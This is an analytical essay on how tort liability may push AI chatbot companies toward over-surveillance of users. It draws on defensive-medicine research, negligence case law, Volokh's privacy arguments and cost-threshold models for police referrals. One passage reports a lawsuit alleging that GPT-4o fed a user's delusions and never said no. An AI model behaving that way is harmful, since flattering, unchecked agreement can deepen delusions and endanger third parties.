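# Tort liability and over-surveillance in AI safety monitoring

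## What defensive practice means, and what AI companies monitor

Tort liability is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and recover money. The prospect of paying makes people careful, but it can also lead them to take the wrong precautions. For example, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that the patient hardly needs, because having ordered it would help the doctor's defense in court.

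Some plaintiffs sue AI chatbot companies for allegedly seeing signs of violence or suicide in a user's conversations and failing to act, while others sue them for reading users' conversations or passing them on. Suits over missed warnings could push companies into over-surveillance, meaning monitoring that does more harm to users and others than it prevents. Fear of lawsuits could also push companies to monitor less, since a company that never read a threat is harder to blame for ignoring it. Researchers have measured such effects mostly in medicine, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

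### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. It differs from a crime, which the state prosecutes, though one act can be both. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. A jury often decides what counts as reasonable, and it does so knowing that the harm happened.

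Under strict liability, a defendant's liability doesn't depend on how careful it was. For example, a firm that blasts rock typically pays for the neighbours' broken windows even if it took precautions. In a negligence case, a record of careful monitoring can win the case for the defendant, so monitoring has some value to the defendant even when it prevents no harm. Under strict liability, monitoring helps the defendant mainly by preventing harm.

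Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company might seek transcripts, the automated warnings attached to them, and staff messages about whether to call the police. The plaintiff may then use logs the company kept to show it was careful as evidence that somebody saw the danger and did nothing.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests, procedures or visits, or avoid risky patients or procedures, "primarily (but not necessarily solely)" to reduce their exposure to suits for malpractice, or professional negligence. This standard definition comes from *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), a study that two congressional committees requested from the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress.

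Researchers now usually call the first form assurance behaviour and the second avoidance behaviour. In one of the office's test cases, a doctor shows assurance behaviour by ordering a CT scan for a 15-year-old with a minor head injury from a skateboard fall, mainly out of worry about a lawsuit. A family doctor who stops delivering babies because of the legal risk shows avoidance.

A defensive act can still help the patient under this definition. The office deliberately defined defensive medicine by motive and not by result, partly because nobody could judge whether every medical practice was appropriate, and partly because a reform that discourages useless tests may also discourage useful ones. It concluded that most defensive medicine has some benefit. Fear of liability drives doctors to rule out conditions that are very serious but very unlikely, so for every patient whose life a test saves,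 many others get a test that changes nothing. Whether the testing is worth the money depends on how likely the disease is. The office asked whether an expensive test is justified for a patient with a 1 in 15,000 chance of having the disease, but gave no general answer.

Doctors also overestimate their risk of being sued. In a 1989 survey that the office cites, New York doctors put the yearly risk at about 20 per cent, but the actual figure for 1986 was nearer 7 per cent. Extra tests may still protect doctors from claims. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, describes a study in which doctors with high hospital spending had a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5 per cent for doctors who spent about half as much. This is only a correlation, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

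The 1994 definition needs one change to fit AI companies, which is to count extra logs and reports as assurance behaviour. The office left out careful record-keeping because it was hard to measure and more clearly good for patients, but logs and reports are much of what liability could increase at a chatbot company. Some medical researchers already use the wider sense. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, lists fuller documentation among the most frequent defensive practices.

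### What doctors report about themselves

David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues published the best-known survey in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2005. In May 2003 they questioned Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits: emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedic surgery, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. The journal's press release, Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, gives the main results. Of the doctors approached, 824 replied, or 65 per cent. Among them, 93 per cent reported practising defensive medicine and 92 per cent reported assurance behaviour, such as extra tests and referrals to other doctors. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43 per cent named a scan or X-ray that the patient did not clinically need. Avoidance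 was also common, with 42 per cent having restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients who seemed likely to sue.

One motive the doctors gave, leaving a trail of evidence to support their judgement, has an obvious parallel in AI monitoring. *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005), a release from the survey's funder, Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that specialists often used technology for this purpose.

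The 93 per cent figure does not measure how much defensive medicine doctors practise, because a doctor who orders one needless scan a year counts the same as one who orders ten a day. The answers are also unreliable. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, doctors who dislike malpractice law have a political reason to exaggerate, and a questionnaire that mentions lawsuits prompts them to think of lawsuits. Other errors lead surveys to understate defensive practice. Some doctors treat the questions as a test of clinical knowledge and give only clinical reasons. Habits that began as legal protection can also become normal medicine, so that younger doctors follow them without knowing why. Finally, Pennsylvania was in an insurance crisis in 2003, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary times.

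Studies that count decisions produce much lower estimates. The office sent its own surveys to 5,865 doctors. The surveys described patients without hinting that malpractice was the subject, although fear of a suit was one of five reasons respondents could tick. The office had picked the cases to provoke defensive choices, but for the typical procedure only about 8 per cent of the doctors who chose it did so mainly for fear of a suit. In the most extreme case, the skateboard injury, almost half the respondents would have ordered the CT scan, 45 per cent of them mainly for legal reasons. The office concluded from these results that conscious fear of liability drives less than 8 per cent of diagnostic procedures overall.

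Later researchers asked doctors to track real orders. Insurance Journal (2011) reported on 72 Pennsylvania orthopaedic surgeons who marked each test as clinically required or defensive. About 20 per cent of their imaging was defensive, and it made up 35 per cent of imaging costs because so much of it was MRI. Medical Xpress' *Measuring defensive medicine costs on three hospital services* (2014) reports that in a study by Michael Rothberg of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues, 28 per cent of orders were at least partly defensive, but wholly defensive orders made up only 2.9 per cent of costs. Doctors' attitudes to defensive medicine did not correlate with what they spent. That last result is the most damaging for surveys of opinion, since it suggests that the doctors who express the most worry are not the ones who spend the most.

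These tallies still rely on doctors knowing their own motives, so I would trust them for little more than a rough range, from a few per cent to a fifth of decisions depending on the specialty.

### How AI companies monitor users

Safety monitoring at an AI company happens in steps, and fear of lawsuits could affect each one separately. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of these steps for ChatGPT.

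OpenAI first scans with software, including classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless. It also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A hit produces a flag, an automated mark that a conversation or account may be dangerous. Because one message can look innocent on its own, OpenAI also searches for patterns across a long conversation or several conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported in October 2025 that the company takes the same approach to scammers and propaganda networks. This should avoid flagging a user for one dark joke, though it presumably means linking more of what everyone writes.

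Trained staff then read the flagged conversation, its context and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, penalise the user for breaking the rules, or pass the case up for closer investigation. The classifier's sensitivity therefore largely determines how many private conversations staff read. If the company makes the classifier more sensitive, it will miss fewer threats, but staff will read more conversations from novelists, historians and angry people who have no plans to harm anyone.

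For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account and any others the user holds, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Adults can choose someone to receive similar notices through a feature OpenAI announced in May (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A reviewer checks every such notice before it goes out, and the contact learns that self-harm came up but receives no transcript.

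The most far-reaching step is a referral, in which the company itself reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI refers users to the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The practice is not limited to OpenAI. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes a Florida woman who faced a felony charge after telling Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about violent ideas. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the arrest report describes the usual sequence: Anthropic's systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a person reviewed them, and the police became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the specific case.

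Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the storage periods for its consumer products. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic erases it from its systems within 30 days. If the automated systems have flagged the conversation as a breach of the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A more sensitive classifier would flag more conversations, so more would be reviewed and more could be kept longer. Anthropic may also keep conversations to resolve disputes, so a lawsuit can extend storage directly.

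Customers can also push companies to store less data. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of everything that users sent to or received from its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company dropped the requirement under pressure from business customers, less than three months after those models launched. By then, OpenAI had announced a safety monitoring system that does not retain business customers' prompts. Large firms can evidently bargain over storage, but a person who uses a chatbot as a diary has much less leverage.

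Monitoring users is different from monitoring models. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) distinguishes tests before a model's release, including red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, from monitoring of its use afterwards. Tests before release don't require customers' private conversations. After release, the two kinds of monitoring overlap, because a transcript that shows a user's plan may also show that the chatbot encouraged it. A company that reads fewer transcripts to protect its users' privacy therefore also sees fewer of its product's faults.

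### A test for over-surveillance

Two questions help to sort these measures: whether the company would still take the measure if nobody could sue it, and whether the measure prevents more harm than it causes.

Only the first question concerns liability. Suppose a company hires more reviewers only because its lawyers fear lawsuits, and the reviewers stop a shooting. The measure is defensive but worth having, and tort law has had its intended effect. Suppose instead that the company reports every violent remark to the police so that it can later show a jury it did something. If the reports overwhelm the police with false alarms and send officers to harmless people's homes, the measure is defensive and not worth having. A company might also over-monitor to please regulators or avoid bad publicity, and in that case changing tort law would not help.

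Answering the first question requires comparing places, periods or people with different exposure to lawsuits. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a New York State study in which the odds of a Caesarean delivery were 32 per cent higher in hospitals with the most frequent obstetric claims than in those with the fewest. Two other studies, which the office commissioned in Washington State and New Jersey, found no significant link between malpractice risk and what doctors did, though both were small. Such comparisons can detect differences between doctors under strong and weak legal pressure, but they miss any caution that all doctors share because they read about the same huge verdicts. Comparisons between large AI companies could miss shared caution for the same reason.

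Answering the second question requires counting the harms on both sides, and when attacks are rare, false alarms far outnumber real threats. If one flagged conversation in 15,000 came from a user who was about to attack someone, reviewers would read 14,999 others to find it. That could be a fair tradeoff for saving a life if the only harm were a stranger's brief glance at each transcript, but a terrible one if each flag brought a police visit. The answer can therefore differ for each step that the same flag triggers, such as human review or a call to the police.

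The same questions apply when a company stops reviewing some class of conversations: would it have continued if plaintiffs could not obtain the reviews, and does the privacy that users gain outweigh the warnings that go unread?

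## Cameras and background checks: how negligence law rewards watching people

Courts in negligence cases already weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, which in principle should discourage wasteful surveillance. But the people being watched bear much of the burden of surveillance and rarely take part in the lawsuit, so courts can easily leave that burden out.

In *Tort Law vs. Privacy* (2014), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, drew on several decades of American cases to argue that negligence law steadily pressures landlords, employers and manufacturers to investigate people, watch them and disclose what they find. He argued that this pressure increases as technology gets cheaper.

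### The Hand formula

Judges often express the test for negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability that it would prevent the harm, and L is the size of that harm. Many juries never hear the formula, but even courts that reject it usually treat the three quantities as relevant.

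In an invented example, cameras for a car park cost $40,000 a year and have a 1 per cent yearly chance of preventing an assault that would do $2 million of harm. The expected harm prevented (P × L) is $20,000 a year, so the owner can reasonably do without them. If the price falls to $10,000 a year, an owner without cameras becomes negligent, even though the car park is no more dangerous than before. Software that alerts a guard to the right screen might then raise P to 2 per cent, which would raise the expected harm prevented to $40,000 a year and strengthen the case against an owner without cameras.

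Now suppose that the people who use the car park would together pay $35,000 a year not to be filmed. The full burden is then $45,000, which is more than the cameras are worth even with the better software. The owner's accounts include only the $10,000, so a court that looks only at those accounts will find the owner negligent for not installing the cameras, even though they would do visitors more harm than good.

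### Job applicants, tenants and cameras

Background checks on job applicants show how courts come to expect a precaution as its price falls. In 1968 a New York court thought that a more exhaustive search of an employee's past, apparently one covering convictions in other states, would unfairly burden business. By 1986 an Illinois court saw no evidence that checking truck drivers' criminal records cost too much, given that it might prevent sexual assaults on hitchhikers. In 1994 a Washington court concluded that an employer might have to check even unarmed security guards at concerts.

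Volokh cites a 2010 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional association, in which 73 per cent of 347 respondents ran criminal checks on every candidate and another 19 per cent ran them only for sensitive jobs. Asked for their main reasons, 55 per cent of 310 respondents named lower liability for negligent hiring. Respondents chose whether to take part, and they could give several reasons. The survey therefore has the same weakness as the surveys of doctors. It shows that employers think about lawsuits, but not how many checks they would drop if the lawsuits stopped.

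Courts have treated cameras similarly. In 2005 a federal appeals court cited the low cost of a camera as one reason a property owner might have a duty to install one. Many claims over missing cameras fail, often because nobody could have foreseen the attack. But when courts accepted that an owner could be negligent for having no cameras, Volokh found that their opinions uniformly ignored the privacy of the people the cameras would film.

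Even courts that consider privacy may leave the jury to weigh it. In *Giggers v. Memphis Housing Authority* (2009), a public housing tenant with a history of violence shot and killed another tenant. The Tennessee Supreme Court acknowledged that stricter screening would intrude on tenants' privacy and exclude some people who would never hurt anyone. But it held that the landlord owed its tenants reasonable care against such attacks, and left the jury to decide what steps that required. The ruling gives landlords little guidance in advance on how much screening is enough. A lawyer can say that a jury would probably approve of a lighter policy, but most lawsuits settle before reaching a jury, so even a landlord with a good case may have to pay.

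The closest parallel to a chatbot company's situation is a 2005 New Jersey case, *Doe v. XYC Corp.* An employee had used his work computer to upload indecent photographs of his young stepdaughter, and the company's logs already showed visits to pornographic sites. The court held that the company had a duty to act if the facts were as the girl's mother alleged. It dismissed the privacy objection because the company was entitled to monitor its own computers, so the employee could not expect privacy there. Volokh considers this a mistake. The law lets employers monitor their computers because they own them, but employees still lose privacy when they are monitored. The court's reasoning would turn the right to monitor into a duty, and Volokh notes that it could extend to an internet café or a library. It would apply equally to chatbot companies, since they usually reserve the right to scan conversations.

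Other judges have limited the duty to watch people. A federal appeals court said in 2007 that a hotel cannot keep its guests under continuous surveillance, partly because guests would not give up so much privacy. A New York court refused in 1987 to make a public landlord monitor the treatment of a mentally ill tenant. California courts have declined to make banks inform on suspicious customers. These are no-duty rulings, which let defendants know in advance that they need not take a given precaution. Most include only a sentence or two about privacy.

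### Why privacy lawsuits push back so little

Volokh doubts that privacy lawsuits do much to deter companies from watching people too closely, because the two relevant torts are narrow. The tort of disclosing private facts generally covers only statements to the public, so telling the police or one neighbour rarely counts. It also exempts information in which the listener has a legitimate interest, as a possible victim surely does. The tort of intrusion upon seclusion generally does not cover surveillance in places open to many people, and a good motive, such as preventing crime, helps the defendant.

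Users have a better claim to seclusion in a private conversation with a chatbot than shoppers do in a shopping centre. But consent is generally a defence to both torts, even if the only way to refuse is to give up the job or the service. A company can therefore largely protect itself by describing its monitoring in its terms of use.

Even a weak privacy suit costs money to defend. In 2007 a California court refused to make a mobile home park warn residents about a neighbour who had reportedly waved a gun and threatened to shoot people, partly because a warning would invite suits for defamation and perhaps invasion of privacy. Volokh thinks the privacy claim would probably have failed, but accepts that courts may not want to expose landlords to lawsuits whether or not they warn residents.

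American therapists have strict duties of confidentiality, while AI companies, whose chatbots sometimes imitate therapists, operate under much weaker rules. The legal scholar Anat Lior draws this contrast in the Cobb County Courier's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* and treats it as a reason why a duty to report might be less controversial for AI companies. It is equally a reason to expect too many reports, since a company with weak confidentiality duties risks less by reporting.

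Statutes may protect users more than the torts do. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act covers conversations with chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. The Act generally restricts when a provider may give the police the contents of messages, with an exception for emergencies. If courts accept the argument, the Act would discourage careless referrals to the police more than it would discourage scanning.

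### A cost that falls on someone else

Courts also tend to overlook the loss of privacy. The injured plaintiff can describe the injury and the company can describe its expenses, but the thousands of people the company would have had to watch are absent. The company can speak for them, but jurors may not believe it. As Volokh says, an employer that invokes its workers' privacy to avoid paying damages can easily look insincere.

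Volokh argues that the market would protect too little privacy. If car makers had to pay for accidents that a monitoring device would have prevented, drivers who disliked the device could pay more for a car without one, to cover the maker's extra liability. But privacy also benefits people other than the buyer, for instance because citizens who feel watched may be less willing to resist an unreasonable government. Buyers won't pay for that wider benefit, so too few would choose privacy, and poorer people might be unable to afford it at all.

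Police can also often obtain a business's recordings with a subpoena, which requires neither a warrant nor probable cause. Investigators can therefore use footage from a camera that a landlord installed to avoid liability, even in matters unrelated to the tenants' safety. They could obtain stored conversations the same way if no statute prevented it.

### From cars to chatbots

In 2014 Volokh could find no lawsuit arguing that a product should have been designed to report its owner's misconduct, but thought existing law might support one. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger, including danger to strangers. Capping a car's speed at 75 miles an hour would deprive the driver of extra speed that could be useful in an emergency, but a car that reports speeding to the police keeps all its lawful uses, and the equipment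 is cheap. The victim of a drunk driver could therefore argue that the car was defective because it wasn't designed to detect weaving and call the police.

Volokh extended the argument to AI in a June 2022 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty...* It responded to an article arguing that therapy apps should have a duty to warn, like the one the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision placed on human therapists in California. Volokh called the claim legally plausible but focused more on ordinary products. People generally have no duty to stop someone else's crime, but they must take care when their own actions help a person commit it, for example by lending a car to a dangerous driver. A plaintiff could argue that a voice assistant gives this kind of help when it answers questions from someone planning an attack. Volokh suggested that perhaps there should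 be no such duty, but thought that legislatures or courts might have to act to prevent one.

Since then, people who took no part in a chatbot conversation have begun to sue over it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a complaint by a woman who says that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her. She objects to the product's design, which she describes as never saying no. In March 2026, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist made Volokh's general point about chatbots specifically, writing that holding companies liable for not reporting users' private conversations to the police would undermine privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance (Geist, 2026).

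### When a report is worth making

A simple calculation shows how far a company's interests can diverge from the public's. Suppose that reviewers have read a flagged conversation and put the probability that the user is about to do serious harm at p. If they report a dangerous user, they prevent a loss L. If they report a harmless one, the report costs c. Staying silent has an expected cost of pL, and reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Reporting is the better choice when

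pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to p > c / (c + L)

This applies the Hand formula to a single report, with (1 − p)c as the burden. It is also the usual way to choose between two kinds of error, and the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow says it is familiar from decisions about medical treatment.

The answer depends on whose costs go into c. For society, c includes the fright of an unexpected police visit and the small chance that it escalates into serious harm. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) acknowledges both harms, although it favours mandatory reporting by online services. The company bears neither, so its own c is some staff time and perhaps a lost subscription.

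Suppose, as a made-up example, that L is $10 million and that a false report costs society $50,000 and the company $500.

| Whose costs count | Cost of a false report (c) | Report when p exceeds | False reports per real threat at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $50,000 | about 0.5% | 200 |
| The company | $500 | about 0.005% | 20,000 |

The company's threshold is about a hundred times lower, even though both rows assume the same loss and the same evidence about the user. For conversations at the company's threshold, preventing one $10 million loss would mean making 20,000 false reports, which would do $1 billion of harm.

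The second row assumes that the company would have to pay the whole loss if it stayed silent, but many victims never sue and others lose. If the company expected to pay only 5 per cent of the loss on average, its threshold would rise to about 0.1 per cent, still well below society's. If it expected to pay less than 1 per cent, its threshold would be higher than society's and it would report too rarely. A company reports too much when it bears a larger share of the loss from a missed threat than of the harm from a false report. Stronger liability for missed threats can therefore help up to a point, which comes sooner if false reports cost the company almost nothing.

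Two of the simplifications make reporting look better than it is. Police cannot prevent every attack they hear about, and if they stopped only one in ten, society's threshold would rise to nearly 5 per cent. Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, including some who would have benefited.

### Too much care or too little

The calculation also assumes that a company knows what a court will expect, but a company can't tell from the phrase "reasonable care" how many reviewers to hire. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the usual reference for how such vagueness affects behaviour. The mathematics is in an earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

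In their model, x measures how much risk a defendant takes, L(x) is the expected loss to other people, and F(x) is the probability that a court will find x too risky. The level x* is the best one for society. Whether the defendant will choose that level depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the loss and the probability of liability rise with x. If the result is positive, the defendant takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the defendant is too careful. The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability altogether, which makes care less worthwhile. The second reflects the fact that a little more care lowers the chance of having to pay for the entire loss.

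Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's product does $10 million of expected harm a year and the company has a 40 per cent chance of being liable for it, so its expected damages are $4 million. An extra layer of monitoring would cost $1 million and prevent only $800,000 of harm, leaving society worse off. But if the monitoring also impressed juries enough to cut the chance of liability to 30 per cent, expected damages would fall to 30 per cent of $9.2 million, or $2.76 million. The company would buy the monitoring because the $1.24 million it saved in expected damages would exceed the $1 million cost.

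Another precaution, an improvement to the model that no jury would notice, also prevents $800,000 of harm but costs only $500,000. Society should want it, but the chance of liability stays at 40 per cent, so the company expects to save only $320,000 and declines. The same vague standard has therefore produced too much of one precaution and too little of the other. Logs, human reviews and police reports are easy to show to a jury, so companies are likely to overuse them.

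The incentive to be too careful comes from making a negligent defendant pay for the whole loss. If defendants paid only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, one that fell just short of the standard would owe almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty would then lead only to too little care. Courts sometimes make a defendant pay for the whole loss, particularly when carelessness raised the probability of an accident and nobody can say which accidents would have happened anyway. A chatbot company that missed a threat could well be in that position.

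Large companies have reason to dislike this uncertainty even when they could adapt to it. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that sophisticated corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. AI companies might likewise accept a reporting duty stricter than their users would like if they knew exactly what it required.

### Surveillance that companies would buy anyway

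Some of the surveillance in Volokh's cases works. He cites a study of publicly funded cameras in San Francisco, which found that property crime fell by 23 per cent within 100 feet of them. That is a substantial benefit, but the negligence suits mostly concern violence, and cameras that deter theft may not deter people acting in a rage. Volokh does not argue that privacy should always take priority, and he deliberately avoids calling these precautions violations of privacy because some of them may be worth requiring.

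Businesses also watch people for reasons other than liability. Shops want to catch thieves, and employers want honest staff. The maker of the Taser stun gun required buyers of one model to pass a background check, and designed its cartridges to scatter tags printed with a serial number so that the police could trace misuse. As far as Volokh could tell, neither measure was a response to liability.

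AI companies also have reasons besides liability to monitor their users. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) calls it unremarkable that OpenAI, like many companies, had a system to monitor for abuse. Such a system helps a company catch fraud and avoid bad publicity, so it would exist in some form even if nobody could sue over a missed threat. Liability is more likely to affect how the company runs the system, including how sensitive the classifier is and how readily staff call the police. Court opinions cannot show how large that effect is, because they record what judges required of defendants, not what defendants would have done without the threat of liability.

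## Damage caps and other state malpractice reforms

American states have limited malpractice suits at different times and in different ways, so researchers can compare doctors whose legal exposure fell with doctors whose exposure stayed the same, which they can't do using court opinions.

The most studied reform is the damage cap, a legal limit on the money a plaintiff can recover, usually for noneconomic harm such as pain and suffering. A cap reduces what a doctor can owe for breaching a duty without changing the duty itself. *How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending* (Stockley 2019), written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, examined 11 states that adopted caps after 1999. Caps that had been in force for at least three years reduced malpractice payouts by an estimated 34 per cent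 and insurance premiums by an estimated 20 per cent. Doctors also faced fewer claims, which matters because their insurance pays the damages but doesn't make up for lost time or reputation.

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and found that only caps on noneconomic damages consistently reduced doctors' legal risk. These caps are therefore the best test of whether doctors change their behaviour when lawsuits become less of a threat.

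### Elderly heart patients in the 1980s

The best-known study of these reforms is *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), by the economists Kessler and McClellan. They analysed the records of elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They separated reforms that directly reduce awards, such as damage caps and bans on punitive damages, from indirect ones, such as limits on lawyers' fees. They measured how intensively doctors treated each patient by adding up a year's hospital spending, and recorded deaths, further heart attacks and heart failure.

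*The Medical Liability System* (Kessler 2005) gives the raw averages in 1991 dollars. The lower rows cover ischaemic heart disease, a milder form of the illness that causes heart attacks.

| Patients and states | Spending, 1984 | Spending, 1990 | Growth | Died within a year, 1984 | Died within a year, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, no direct reform | $10,194 | $12,618 | 23.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% |
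| Heart attack, direct reform in 1985–87 | $11,304 | $13,186 | 16.6% | 39.5% | 35.3% |
| Ischaemic disease, no direct reform | $9,439 | $12,083 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| Ischaemic disease, direct reform in 1985–87 | $10,527 | $12,300 | 16.8% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

For heart attacks, spending grew 7.2 percentage points less in the reforming states than in the others, which is a rough estimate of the reforms' effect. Comparing growth this way is called difference-in-differences, and most later studies of caps use it. It removes any fixed difference between the two groups of states, but it assumes that spending would have grown equally fast in both without the reforms.

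After adjusting for patients' characteristics and for state politics and regulation, Kessler and McClellan estimated that direct reforms cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent without substantially changing deaths or complications. Indirect reforms had little effect on spending. The saving was larger for ischaemic disease, perhaps because more of those patients were borderline candidates for intensive treatment.

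Liability pressure led hospitals to spend more than $500,000 for each additional heart attack patient who survived a year, according to the same study. Even if the extra treatment was as effective as the statistical uncertainty allowed, it cost more than $100,000 per additional survivor. By comparison, the general growth in heart attack treatment between 1984 and 1990 cost about $50,000 per year of life saved.

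Kessler and McClellan checked whether the reforming states were simply different by looking at laws that shortened the deadline for suing. Those laws should not have affected these patients, whose injuries are apparent at once, and they had no detectable effect. But the table shows that the reforming states were already spending about 11 per cent more per patient in 1984, a difference this check might miss. Medicare began paying hospitals at rates set in advance that same year. If the new rates limited spending most in expensive states, spending there would have slowed with or without a cap.

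### Later estimates of total spending

CBO ran into this problem in its own research. In 2004 it found no evidence that limits on liability reduced spending on hospitalised Medicare patients (American Medical News, 2004). A 2006 analysis first showed a 5.2 per cent drop in Medicare's hospital spending after caps. When CBO controlled for hospital prices before the payment change, the drop shrank to 1.6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, according to the draft *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017).

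New research then persuaded CBO that the savings were real. CBO (2009) estimated that a national package of reforms would cut health spending by 0.5 per cent, or about $11 billion that year. Cheaper insurance for doctors accounted for 0.2 percentage points and fewer services for the other 0.3. CBO also thought doctors would cut services to Medicare patients more than services to others.

Academic studies of Medicare were already casting doubt on this. Frank Sloan and John Shadle (2009) examined patients hospitalized with heart attacks, breast cancer, diabetes or stroke between 1984 and 2000. Their results varied by illness, but Courtemanche and Garuccio classify the study as finding no detectable effect of tort reform on Medicare payments or patient survival.

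Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Spending under Medicare's Part A, which covers hospital care, did not change significantly. Spending under Part B, which covers doctors' services, rose by about 4 per cent. They also re-examined the caps of the 1980s. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, they found a fall in spending like Kessler and McClellan's when they used similar control variables, but it almost disappeared when they added more controls.

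Stockley's analysis for CBO, which covered 1999 to 2014, also found no saving for Medicare. Total spending was about 1 per cent higher after a cap, a difference that chance could explain. Acute hospital spending fell by 3 per cent, but spending on home care, hospices, nursing facilities and similar services rose by more than 7 per cent. Stockley doubted that caps had caused all of this increase, because no other research suggested that those providers were especially sensitive to malpractice law.

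CBO now assumes that caps have no effect on Medicare spending but save about 1 per cent on privately insured patients and some younger patients in public programmes, the reverse of its 2009 view. The 1 per cent comes mainly from one study's results for health plans in which the employer paid the medical costs itself. The study also found a similar saving from reforms to the collateral source rule, which covers payments plaintiffs receive from other sources such as health insurance. Stockley considered that result implausible because those reforms don't appear to reduce doctors' liability, so the estimate for caps may be unreliable too.

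Lower liability could, perhaps surprisingly, increase spending. Stockley describes four ways doctors might depart from the best treatment, two defensive and two financial.

| Doctor's behaviour | Effect of liability on it | Amount of treatment after a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering needless care for legal protection (assurance) | Encourages it | Falls |
| Avoiding risky patients or procedures (avoidance) | Encourages it | Rises |
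| Providing needless care because it pays well | Restrains it | Rises |
| Withholding useful care because it pays badly | Restrains it | Falls |

A cap weakens all four effects at once, so total spending could stay level while doctors changed much of what they did.

### Which heart tests changed

Studies of particular services can detect changes that cancel out in the totals. The published version of *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2019) used a random 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients. The 2017 draft describes about two million patients a year, and mainly compares nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 with 20 that had none.

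Scans seem to have become more common after the caps, although they should have become rarer if doctors order them to protect themselves. The draft estimates about five extra cardiac stress tests a year per 1,000 patients, on a base of 96, and six extra CT scans, on a base of 190. The increase in stress tests may partly continue an earlier trend, but the draft reports no sign of a fall. Invasive heart procedures became about 3 per cent less common, but that evidence is weaker, partly because a 2007 trial had found little benefit from stents in patients with stable heart disease, which could have reduced stent use anyway.

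In a 2018 companion study, Steven Farmer and colleagues offered an explanation by tracking the order in which doctors tested for blocked heart arteries. A doctor can begin with a stress test, which checks the heart under exertion, or go straight to catheterisation, which is more accurate but requires threading a tube into the heart. According to Moghtaderi and colleagues, the overall rate of testing did not change after states capped damages, but doctors more often started with the stress test. They then sent far fewer of those patients on to catheterisation, and fewer of all the patients they tested received a stent or bypass surgery.

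The study concluded that doctors with less to fear from a lawsuit are more willing to accept an uncertain result. The additional stress tests were therefore part of a less aggressive approach, which a count of tests alone would have missed. Similarly, a chatbot company that raised more flags but made fewer referrals could be taking a less aggressive approach.

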